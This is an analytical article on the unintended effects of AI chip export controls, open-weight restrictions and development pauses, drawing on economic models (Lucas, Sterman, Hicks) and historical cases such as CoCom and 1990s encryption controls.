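# Unpredicted effects of AI export controls, open-weight restrictions and pauses

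## The policy levers, the system they act on, and what each was predicted to do

Governments and AI companies try to slow artificial intelligence, or influence who gets it, mainly by restricting chip sales and the release of trained models, and by pausing development. In January 2026 the US government began allowing approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip it had previously kept from China. By November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had let in only small quantities and would not approve large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

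### The levers and their purposes

AI developers need compute (processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres) to train models and run them for users. Export controls on AI restrict foreign buyers' access to compute by forbidding the sale or supply of listed goods, services or technology to them without a government licence. The American controls on AI chips took their present form on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that grants licences, announced them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

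The October rules required suppliers to get a licence before sending China the most advanced AI chips, parts for a supercomputer, or equipment for a factory that made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or later (smaller numbers are newer). Officials would by default refuse licences for factories owned by Chinese companies, but would review applications for factories owned by multinationals case by case. The rules also covered some goods made outside the United States if the buyer was one of 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which suppliers may sell controlled goods only under licence.

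For four years after that, a Chinese company that could not import chips could still rent them in a data centre abroad, which is known as remote access. A rule of 16 November 2026 aims to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the operator later starts renting them to such a company.

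Restrictions on release apply to the trained model rather than the hardware. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and whoever has those numbers has the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and only answers queries can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it loses that control over copies once people have downloaded the weights. Supporters of restrictions want to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers, and some also want to keep them away from rival states.

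A laboratory that can query a rival's model can learn from it even if the weights are closed. It can do this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is one form of drafting, a term for everything a lagging laboratory gains from following a leader. Drafting also includes gains from methods the leader has already proved and from data that has become cheaper to produce.

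A pause is a decision to stop training or releasing models above some level of ability, for a fixed time or until the developer meets a condition. One company can pause alone, several can agree to pause together, or a government can order a pause. The purpose is to let safety research, testing and law catch up with what the models can do.

### The system

Nvidia designs chips such as the H200. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures them using tools that take years or even decades to develop. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, note that only a handful of firms make these tools, all in countries allied to the United States, which is why Washington has focused so heavily on this part of the supply chain. Cloud providers buy the finished chips in bulk and rent out the capacity. Leading laboratories use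 that capacity to train the strongest models, and following laboratories use it to catch up. Users pay for the resulting models, including attackers who want them for fraud or hacking.

Money flows the other way, from users back to chip designers and toolmakers, who spend part of it on the next generation of products. Much of the critics' case depends on this revenue. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, argues that the American market alone is too small to pay for the next generation, so a designer that loses its Chinese customers also loses some of its capacity to stay ahead. Model outputs and methods pass between laboratories through distillation, published papers and downloaded weights, and people move between laboratories too. In September 2022, the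 national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out the Biden administration's technology strategy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He listed attracting foreign scientists and engineers alongside protecting technology, and called the ability to attract them an advantage that was America's to lose.

Governments act at several points in this chain by granting licences, paying subsidies and controlling materials that the other side's factories need. In December 2024, after Washington had tightened its chip rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and ammunition, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US*. China can also get computing power through third countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank,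 had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that chip firms in Japan, South Korea and Europe do not necessarily share the American view of the rivalry with China, and that their governments have not copied the rules Washington uses to control goods made abroad. A company from one of those countries can therefore keep trading with China through an overseas subsidiary.

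The system is therefore coupled, meaning that a change in one part alters the choices open to the others. The direct effect of an export control is to stop a shipment of chips. Second-order effects come about through people's responses to the policy, such as when the buyer rents the same type of chip in Malaysia or the buyer's government pays a domestic firm to make a replacement.

### What people said would happen

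Sullivan stated the aim of the chip controls three weeks before the rules came out. The United States had followed what he called a "sliding scale", which let China advance as long as America stayed a couple of generations ahead. He rejected that approach for advanced logic and memory chips and said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) records that the bureau repeated the phrase at its public briefing on 13 October. In its own announcement, the bureau gave the narrower aim of restricting China's ability to buy and make high-end chips "used in military applications".

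Neither statement is quite a forecast. Sullivan came closest when he argued that controls could harm adversaries and over time degrade their forces, provided the controls were "robust, durable, and comprehensive". His example was the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. His condition makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender of the policy can blame almost any disappointing result on weak enforcement or the absence of allies, sometimes correctly.

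On the day of Sullivan's speech, Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher of Carnegie China forecast in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) that overly zealous controls would damage American suppliers and might do little to stop Chinese firms innovating. Their evidence was a July 2022 finding by the analysis firm TechInsights that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was producing 7-nanometre chips with tools built for the 14-nanometre generation and above. They were criticising limits on sales of older chip-making equipment, a narrower target than later retellings suggest, and nobody had yet seen the October rules. They recommended that Washington put its effort into advancing its own technology.

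William Reinsch, a trade specialist at CSIS, replied to the speech within days in CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*. He complained that Sullivan had not mentioned what the policy would cost high-technology companies that depend on exports, and warned that it could hurt those companies most. He also doubted that the allies would go along, and so that Sullivan's condition would be met. After the rules came out, Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, treated them as a wager that aimed to cripple China's ability to make advanced chips but might not succeed.

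A year later the critics' forecast had become more specific. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) predicted that China would probably retaliate in ways that hurt American technology interests, and that the controls would lead China to supply itself sooner. ITIF objected to the ban on selling chips but not to controls on the hardest-to-replace manufacturing tools, a distinction it still made in 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes much the same argument, though he has a large commercial interest in chip sales to China. According to National Herald's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia return offers China a possible opening in US*, his view is that restrictions encourage Huawei and others to develop alternatives while shutting American firms out of the world's second-largest economy.

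Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, predicted in January 2026 that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales*, 2026). One condition capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to American customers.

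The first warnings about open-weight models concerned misuse. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta, whose LLaMA model had leaked onto the internet, and warned that people could use it for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release with open weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, since its spies could steal them anyway, and would make it more likely that America did not lead at all. Others have predicted that if American companies stop releasing open models, developers around the world will build on Chinese ones.

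The argument over pauses took its usual form in the spring of 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, replied in April that a six-month pause would simply benefit China.

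Most of these people did not say what would prove them wrong, so the last column below gives a test for each prediction. The capability gap is how many months one group's best models trail another's on the same measure. Marginal uplift is how much a tool adds to an attacker's ability beyond what was already available.

| Forecast | Who and when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls give the US a larger lead | Sullivan, September 2022 | A capability gap no wider than it would have been without controls |
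| Controls hurt US suppliers and barely slow Chinese innovation | Bresnick and Sher in ChinaFile, September 2022 | US suppliers' sales hold up while Chinese chipmakers stall |
| Allies may not join | Reinsch, CSIS, September 2022 | Matching rules in the countries that make chip tools |
| China retaliates and becomes self-sufficient sooner | ITIF, October 2023 | No countermeasures; Chinese chip output no higher than its earlier course |
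| Selling the H200 strengthens the US technology ecosystem | Kessler, January 2026 | Chinese firms move to domestic chips just as fast |
| Open weights arm attackers | Blumenthal and Hawley, June 2023 | No marginal uplift over closed models and ordinary tools |
| Restricting open weights costs America its lead | Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Developers stay with American models after they close |
| A pause buys time for safety | Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | The pause ends with no new protocols or tests |
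| A pause benefits China | Schmidt, April 2023 | The capability gap is unchanged afterwards |

### Unintended, unpredicted, unwelcome

An effect is unintended if policymakers were not aiming at it, even if they predicted it. For example, the October 2022 rules included a temporary general licence to reduce short-term disruption to the semiconductor supply chain. Officials had evidently foreseen some disruption and did not want it, but they issued the rules anyway.

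Whether an effect is unpredicted depends on whose predictions one checks. An effect that a policy's proponents missed but others foresaw reflects on the proponents' forecasting. If nobody foresaw it, the system itself may be hard to forecast, which is a much more serious problem for anyone who wants to use these levers again. Opponents of the controls predicted many of the supposed surprises. Sullivan's speech does not discuss Chinese retaliation, but ITIF predicted it in print fourteen months before the minerals ban. Opponents had also named lost American sales and Chinese substitution by the end of 2023.

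The H200 stockpile is a harder case. The complaint that controls cost American firms their Chinese sales makes sense only if Beijing lets Chinese customers buy, which looked like a safe assumption in 2022 but much less so by 2025. ITIF wrote that year that China sought at least 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by the end of the decade and wanted products good enough to replace imports. Anyone who took that goal seriously could have guessed that Beijing would ration a foreign chip when Washington offered it. The refusal may have been unpredictable in 2022 and fairly predictable by the time it happened, so calling it a surprise requires specifying who was surprised and as of when.

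Whether an effect is unwelcome depends on whose interests are at stake. Chips stranded in Hong Kong hurt Nvidia and weaken the reasoning Kessler gave, but they are good news for people in Washington who never wanted the sale.

### The world without the policy

The effect of a control is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and only what happened can be observed. Suppose that after some years of controls the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by seven months. If the gap would otherwise have been two months, the controls lengthened the American lead by five, but if it would have been ten, they backfired and shortened the lead by three. The same problem affects the offset, which is the share of what a control takes away that its target recovers by other routes, because computing it requires knowing how much the control took away.

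In 2023, Huawei launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. According to Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Beijing cited Huawei's new phones as early evidence that China was out-innovating the controls, while American officials cited them as evidence that the controls worked. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the chip was "years behind what we have in the United States". Both sides could be describing the chip correctly. They disagree about what Huawei would have been selling if it had kept free access to foreign foundries and tools, which cannot be determined by examining the phone.

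SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips in July 2022, so the October rules cannot have prompted that achievement, though earlier restrictions on SMIC might have. Timing also complicates ITIF's argument that the controls sped China up. ITIF lists Chinese state semiconductor funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The increase after the controls fits that argument, but the spending began eight years before them, and nobody can say with confidence how large the 2024 fund would have been without the October 2022 rules.

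*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. It cites DeepSeek's strong, cheap models as an example of developers working around scarce hardware, though it grants that controls do seem to limit the compute Chinese companies have. Scarcity did not stop DeepSeek from building good models, but its success doesn't show what it would have built with more chips.

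The policy has also kept changing while researchers try to measure its effects. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule that capped chip sales to about 120 countries, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. The US government restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, and later allowed sales of the stronger H200. Buyers anticipated some of the changes. Eitel notes that Japan and the Netherlands took months to follow the American rules of 2022, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile Japanese and Dutch tools. Comparing purchases before and after the allied rules would therefore mix the effect of the restrictions with the effect of the stockpiling.

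Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the policy. Some compare firms affected by a rule with similar firms that were not, and assume the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Others extend a trend from before the rule, or model how laboratories behave with and without the policy. Comparing firms is usually the most convincing method, but in a coupled system the policy can also affect the comparison group. For example, when a listed company loses its foreign supplier, an unlisted Chinese competitor may win its orders or a share of a new subsidy. The measured difference will then overstate or understate the true effect, depending on whether the policy helped or hurt the comparison group.

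## Why a restriction sets off responses elsewhere in the system

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 essay by the American sociologist Robert Merton, lists several reasons why deliberate action so often has results that nobody anticipated. People act on incomplete knowledge because they don't have time to find out more. They assume that what worked before will work again. Sometimes they want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider later effects, or they feel that their values oblige them to act whatever the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the situation it describes. Marx forecast growing misery for the working class, socialists spread the message, and workers organised, which slowed the process he had forecast. A government that announces its aims runs a similar risk. When Sullivan said in September 2022 that America must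 keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, he also gave Chinese firms and officials a reason to plan for tighter restrictions.

Policymakers might hope to estimate such responses from past data. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that in general they cannot. The forecasting models of his day had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is chance, and θ is a set of numbers describing how people behave. Economists estimated θ from history, put in a new policy x and read off the result. Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions people made while they expected the old policy to continue. If the policy changes, their best decisions change, and θ changes with them. Take an estimate of how Chinese firms' chip purchases responded to price before October 2022. It describes buyers who expected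 to be able to buy again the following year, and after that month they could no longer count on it.

Lucas thought that outsiders could still forecast how people would respond to a stable rule that everyone understood. When officials make a series of decisions with no announced pattern, he expected people's adjustment to be "unsystematic, and econometrically unpredictable". American chip policy looks much more like the second case, since officials reversed decisions on Nvidia's chips and withdrew a worldwide cap on chip sales in May 2025, two days before it was due to apply.

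Neither argument implies that responses will push against the policy. That claim comes from system dynamics, a method of modelling organisations and economies as networks of feedback. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, uses the term "policy resistance" for cases where the system's response defeats the intervention. A manager acts to close the gap between the situation and the goal, but other people have goals too, and they "react to restore the balance we have upset". For example, smokers who switched to low-tar cigarettes smoked more of them and held the smoke in longer, so they took in more carcinogens.

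Delays make this worse, because decision-makers who cannot yet see the effect of their last move often make another. Sterman describes a board game in which players run a simple beer supply chain. Each player has only one customer and one supplier, yet their costs are ten times higher than the lowest possible. People also reason badly about stocks and flows. Graduate students at an elite business school averaged 46% on a task that asked them to draw the water level in a bathtub from its inflow and outflow. The distinction matters for chips because an export control reduces the inflow but not the installed stock.

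Sterman chose examples of disappointing interventions to illustrate the idea, and he does not count the interventions that worked. His examples are a reason to look for feedback before restricting anything, but they don't show that restrictions usually fail.

### What a buyer does when supply stops

The simplest response is substitution. A company that cannot buy the controlled chip takes the best alternative it can get in quantity, such as a weaker chip that the rules still allow or a domestic one. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) credits the economist Albert Hirschman with measuring a country's dependence on a trade relation by the extent to which the country could not replace it, as a buyer or as a seller. Substitution is easiest where a near-equivalent already exists and its makers have spare capacity. It is harder where engineers have written years of software for one product,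 or where only a handful of firms can make the product at all, as with the tools for advanced chip factories. Allies' rules matter because the nearest substitute is often a foreign supplier whose government has no matching restriction.

Diversion gets the buyer the original product by a longer route. The control creates a shortage, the price in the restricted country rises above the price elsewhere, and an intermediary in a third country buys at the lower price and ships onward. The trade pays as long as

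price gap > extra transport and paperwork + (chance of being caught × loss if caught).

AI chips are well suited to smuggling because they are small and very valuable. Tougher enforcement raises smugglers' expected costs and drives some of them out, but it also makes the chips scarcer, which widens the price gap for those who remain. Renting chips in a data centre abroad avoids the border altogether, so customs checks cannot stop it. Renting does require a country with enough electricity and data centres and no rule against serving the customer, so a licence requirement that applies to the customer rather than the shipment can limit it.

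Buyers can also move before the rule does. Lucas's own example, a tax credit for firms that buy equipment, shows why stockpiling can be so large. A permanent credit makes machines cheaper this year and every year after, so firms have no reason to hurry. If they expect the credit to vanish next year, they bring purchases forward. Lucas calculated the ratio of the two effects as

(2 + r − δ) / (r + δ),

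where r is the annual cost of capital and δ the share of the equipment that wears out each year. With r at 14% and δ at 15%, a credit that firms expect to be fleeting raises the stock of equipment they want by about seven times as much as one they take to be permanent. Under a more realistic pattern, with the credit off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He warned that both figures depend on firms completing their adjustment within a year.

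An expected export control gives buyers the same incentive, because they can buy at today's price goods that may later be unobtainable. The incentive is strongest for durable goods. If equipment wore out at 40% a year, Lucas's formula would give a ratio of about three rather than seven. This suggests that a long warning weakens a control on factory tools, which stay useful for years, more than a control on AI chips, which newer models soon outclass. Stockpiling also makes a control seem to achieve little until the stock runs down.

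Invention is the slowest response. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Expensive compute should therefore encourage laboratories to find methods that need less of it, and encourage chip designers and the state to make their own chips. The strength of this incentive depends on how long people expect the control to last. A six-month shortage would not justify building a chip factory, but a company may build one at a loss if it believes it will never again have a reliable foreign supplier. AI experiments also use compute, so a severe shortage can hold back the research it is supposed to encourage.

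Compute-saving methods are weaker evidence of backfire than they look. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) cite two Chinese models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, that were trained to a high standard on chips allowed under the export rules. They say the companies used common techniques, which suggests that the permitted chips were good enough, not that scarcity produced a breakthrough. And if a Chinese laboratory does find a method that needs less compute and publishes it, American laboratories can use it on a larger stock of chips.

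### How much the buyer recovers

An example with invented numbers shows how these responses combine. A buyer would have 100 units of compute without any control, and the control removes 60. Smuggling brings back 10, renting abroad 15 and domestic chips 20. Together they offset 45 of the 60 units lost, or 75%, which leaves the buyer with 85 units, a net loss of 15.

That calculation treats all three routes as immediate. If domestic chip output instead rises evenly from zero to 20 units over five years, the buyer at first recovers only 25 units, so the offset is 42% and the net loss is 35. Over the five years, the buyer loses 125 unit-years of compute instead of 75. Someone who measures the offset in the first year will call the control a success, but may call it a failure by the fifth. The early loss may be enough for a government that only wants to hold a rival back for a few years.

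Growth in demand changes the answer more. If the buyer would have had 200 units by the fifth year without the control, and the control still blocks 60% of them, it blocks 120 units. If the other routes still supply 45 units, the offset falls to 38% and the net loss rises to 75 units. If smugglers, landlords and domestic factories have all doubled their supply, the offset is again 75%, but the net loss is now 30 units.

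| Invented case | Without control | Control removes | Other routes restore | Offset | Net loss | Buyer has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes work at once | 100 | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 | 85 |
| First year, no domestic chips yet | 100 | 60 | 25 | 42% | 35 | 65 |
| Fifth year, demand doubled, routes have not grown | 200 | 120 | 45 | 38% | 75 | 125 |
| Fifth year, demand and routes both doubled | 200 | 120 | 90 | 75% | 30 | 170 |

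In the third row the buyer has 125 units, a quarter more than the 100 it could have had at the start without any control. A journalist comparing the two dates would correctly report that China's compute had grown despite the controls, even though the buyer had 75 fewer units than it would have had without the control.

The routes also compete with one another. A smuggled foreign chip takes a sale from a domestic chipmaker, so stopping smuggling enlarges the domestic chipmaker's market. If customs officers cut off all 10 smuggled units in the first row and the buyer replaces 4 with rented or domestic chips, the net loss rises by only 6. Adding up what each route could supply alone will therefore overstate the total, and counting seized shipments will overstate what enforcement achieved. Counts of the chips that reached China are much less tidy than this arithmetic.

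### Retaliation and fragmentation

Unlike the buyer, the buyer's government can withhold exports that the restricting country cannot easily replace, as China did with gallium, germanium and antimony in December 2024. Factories in the restricting country then face shortages, and their owners press for the original control to be relaxed. Retaliation is effective when one country supplies nearly all of something and newcomers need years to start producing it. It is less effective when the retaliator's own exporters would suffer badly, or when using it once would prompt customers to switch suppliers permanently.

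Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use a formal model to show how a dominant country, or hegemon, can coerce others by threatening to change trade or financial relationships. This power comes from the same economies of scale and specialisation that create the gains from trade. They make the hegemon's suppliers better and cheaper as more of the world uses them, which leaves other suppliers as poor substitutes. Other governments respond by subsidising alternatives or limiting their reliance on the hegemon. Each may be acting sensibly for itself, but every country that leaves makes the shared network a little less valuable to those that stay, which gives them more reason to leave. The countries can end up more fragmented than any of them would have chosen. The summary of the paper published by the Bank for International Settlements calls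 this spiral a "fragmentation doom loop".

In an earlier version of the paper, Clayton and colleagues report that power grows disproportionately as the hegemon nears control of the whole supply of an input. A standard formula from economics, separate from their estimates, shows how that can happen. When a factory loses a supplier that accounted for a share s of its spending on some type of input, the cost of that input rises by a factor of

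(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)),

where σ, which must exceed 1, measures how easily suppliers replace one another. With an invented σ of 3, losing a supplier with half the spending raises the cost by about 40%. At three-quarters the cost doubles, and at 95% it rises about four and a half times. A country that cuts its reliance on one supplier from 95% to 75% has thus removed most of the threat while still doing most of its buying there. Clayton and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their estimates: diversifying a few key sectors would buy much of the available security with little overall fragmentation. They also find that a hegemon can gain by committing itself to limit coercion, because other countries will then stay in its network.

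If that is right, frequent changes to American chip rules give third countries a reason to hedge, even when the rules do not currently apply to them. Counting chips will not measure this drawback.

The model fits chip controls only in part. A hegemon that wants concessions would rather threaten than act, because carrying out the threat destroys the trade that gave it leverage. Sullivan's aim was to hold China back, which requires Washington to stop the sale. Permitting H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue looks more like the bargaining in the model. According to *Economic Power in International Trade*, Clayton and colleagues also do not examine how a country's position in the trade network lets it do lopsided damage. Because an equilibrium model compares settled positions, it is little help in estimating whether a domestic chip industry will take three years or fifteen to develop.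 The model also leaves out laboratories learning from each other's products, which in AI may matter as much as the trade in hardware.

### What happens to the leader's own pace

Controls also take customers away from chip designers in the country that imposes them, and domestic rivals in the closed market earn the revenue those designers lose. ITIF argues that this loss slows the designers' next products. That holds if the closed market supplied a large share of profits and research spending depends on current income. It fails if the designers cannot make enough chips to meet demand, because they can sell the chips that would have gone to China to other customers at a similar price. The argument can therefore be weak during a boom and strong in the slump that follows, even if the rule stays the same.

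Drafting ties a follower's speed to the leader's, because the further behind the follower is, the more there is to copy. A toy model captures this. Let the leader improve at g points a year. The follower improves at a points a year through its own work, plus k times the gap between them. The gap G then changes at the rate

dG/dt = g − a − kG,

and it stops changing when G = (g − a)/k.

With invented values of 12 points a year for g, 6 for a and 0.8 for k, the gap settles at 7.5 points, or seven and a half months of the leader's progress. From then on the follower improves at 12 points a year, as fast as the leader. A tighter chip control that cuts the follower's own progress from 6 points a year to 4 widens the gap to 10 points, where it settles again. In this model, a permanent control adds a fixed number of months to the lead rather than making it grow indefinitely. Halving k, by hiding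 methods and blocking distillation, would double the gap from 7.5 to 15 points. Drafting is likely to be weak when leaders keep their best models to themselves, or when progress depends on raw compute that copying cannot replace.

In the same model, a pause has mixed effects. If the leader stops for six months and the follower does not, the gap falls from 7.5 points to about 2.6, which is what Schmidt feared when he said a pause would benefit China. But the follower slows as it catches up, because it has less to copy. If the leader permanently slows to 8 points a year, the follower eventually slows to 8 as well. So a pause can reduce the American lead and delay Chinese progress at the same time, and people who worry about the lead will judge it differently from people who worry about the technology. The model-based estimates address how much a follower gains from copying in practice.

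A pause may also lead to faster progress later, because unused chips, data and methods accumulate while nobody is allowed to train a larger model. This accumulation is called an overhang. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that laboratories treble the size of their largest training run every year. Without a pause, they would go from 1 to 3 to 9 over two years. If they skip the middle run but keep building data centres, they can go straight from 1 to 9. The pause has then cut out a model they could have studied without delaying the larger one, which makes it worse than useless unless the safety work done in the meantime was worth more than what they would have learned from that model. If investors stop paying for data centres during the pause, the next run might be only 3, and the delay lasts. The overhang is much smaller when a pause also limits chip production than when it only bans large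 training runs.

### Rules that use compute as a proxy for danger

A regulator that wants to restrict dangerous models needs a way to identify them. Danger is hard to measure before release, but officials can count the calculations used in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations posed systemic risk. Gupta and Reddie observe that the executive order was concerned with what models could do, chiefly help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but its threshold measured the computation used to train them.

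A developer that wants to stay under a training-compute threshold can improve its models in ways the threshold does not measure. It can use more efficient training methods, distil a large model into a small one, or spend extra compute when the model answers a question. Even if nobody tries to avoid the rule, more capable models will fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If training methods became twice as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need a quarter of that in two years, and a rule set at 10^26 would no longer cover it even though its abilities were the same.

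Gupta and Reddie's military examples concern models that never came near a compute threshold. The Ukrainian armed forces run models with millions of parameters on small processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A system trained on Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, picks out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. These cases show that a compute threshold misses some weapons, but not that activity moved in response to the rule, since armies wanted small, cheap targeting systems anyway. The Chinese models trained on compliant chips are better evidence of such a response, because the chip rules determined what their developers could buy.

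Gupta and Reddie also argue that a policy's aim drifts when a proxy stands in for it. Washington never defined the "weaponisation" it wanted to prevent, so nobody had to show whether a rule was preventing it. When the Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the worldwide chip framework, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, and did not discuss the uses of AI that the framework was supposed to prevent. The approval of H200 sales followed in December. A new administration with other priorities could have done all this even under a precise definition, so the lack of one cannot be the whole explanation. But a definition would have obliged officials to say why the danger had become smaller or more acceptable. The aims were also mixed from the start, since Sullivan spoke of a general lead and the Commerce Department spoke of military uses.

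They propose defining weaponisation by intent and demonstrated capability, and testing models against benchmarks that officials keep updating. This would measure something closer to the harm, but nobody can test every model in the world. A compute threshold still seems a reasonable way to choose which general-purpose models to test first, provided officials don't treat low compute as proof that a model is safe.

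### Why the direction is easier to predict than the size

Theory implies that substitution and diversion among existing products can weaken a control but cannot on their own make it backfire. A buyer who freely chose foreign chips must have thought them the best value, so a control that pushes the buyer onto alternatives that were already available cannot leave the buyer better off.

The target of a control can end up better off only if the control causes the alternatives to improve. Economies of scale make that possible. No single company gains by being the first to adopt a domestic chip with poor software, but a control pushes them all onto it together, and the software improves as they use it and report its faults. A control can also prompt state subsidies and compute-saving inventions that improve the alternatives. The American lead can shrink even without any Chinese gain, if lost revenue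 slows American companies. In theory, then, a control can lengthen the lead, leave it unchanged or shorten it, depending on which mechanisms are at work.

The size of the response depends on how easily one chip replaces another, how quickly followers copy, and how many years a factory takes to reach volume production. The values used above, 3 for σ and 0.8 for k, were invented, and other plausible values would have given quite different answers. Theory does not determine these quantities, so researchers have to estimate them from data, and by Lucas's argument the estimates may not hold after the next change of policy.

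## What earlier export controls and research moratoria did

Some earlier restrictions are old enough for their long-run results to be visible. Historians and officials mostly agree about what happened after each one, but not about how much of it would have happened anyway.

### Western technology and the Soviet Union

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). They wanted to withhold goods, particularly computing equipment, that could add to Soviet military and economic power, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. After China entered the Korean War, Washington led the creation of a second committee, ChinCom, which had even stricter limits for China and became part of CoCom in 1957 (Marks 2023).

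The allies wanted to keep the Soviet Union from reaching parity in advanced technology, and it never did, but it is much less clear that the embargo was the reason. A review from the Hoover Institution reports that analysts, then and since, have mainly blamed failures inside the Soviet system. Even studies designed to find an effect of the controls found no substantial evidence of a significant one. According to AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them idle years later, while 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Soviet offices made so little use of the Western machines they could buy that the embargoed ones might not have helped them much either.

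One breach of the embargo, however, suggests that it did hold back some Soviet technology. Mastanduno (2025) writes that in 1987 American intelligence analysts found propellers on Soviet submarines that were quieter and more sophisticated than any Soviet industry had made before. Investigators learned that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines in violation of CoCom's rules. Soviet engineers could use the technology once they had it. But submarines were a military priority, and we can't tell from one product how much the embargo held back Soviet technology as a whole.

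*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a master's thesis on the 1960s, argues that Soviet technology policy changed in response to Western controls, and that policies on both sides widened the computer gap more than anticipated. If so, the controls had an unpredicted effect that favoured the countries imposing them. ChinaTalk's history describes an unwelcome effect: the Soviets became excellent at smuggling and reverse-engineering computers because of the embargo. AFSA's article treats Moscow's hard lobbying against the controls as perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they worked. The lobbying suggests that Soviet officials found the controls burdensome, but not how burdensome. I think these sources support only the conclusion that the embargo probably widened an existing gap, by an amount nobody has measured.

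### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities as a 56-bit one. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption because foreign adversaries and criminals could use it to hide their communications. Officials also wanted companies to build in key recovery, which lets an authorised third party obtain the key.

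The US government relaxed its encryption export controls in stages between 1996 and 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the government eased the rules in 1996 for products with key recovery, then in 1998 for 56-bit products generally and for stronger products exported to certain customers, such as insurers and subsidiaries of American companies. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most users outside "terrorist countries" after a technical review. It issued the regulations in January 2000.

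The usual explanation for the loosening of US encryption export rules is that foreign buyers could already get comparable products elsewhere. WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* says that foreign producers working under weaker rules readily supplied them. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University conducted one of the first surveys of encryption products developed outside the United States and found a growing number. The university's project page, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, says only that the survey "arguably" led to changes in the rules. Exporting countries had also agreed in December 1998 to loosen their shared controls, and American companies and privacy groups had been lobbying for years.

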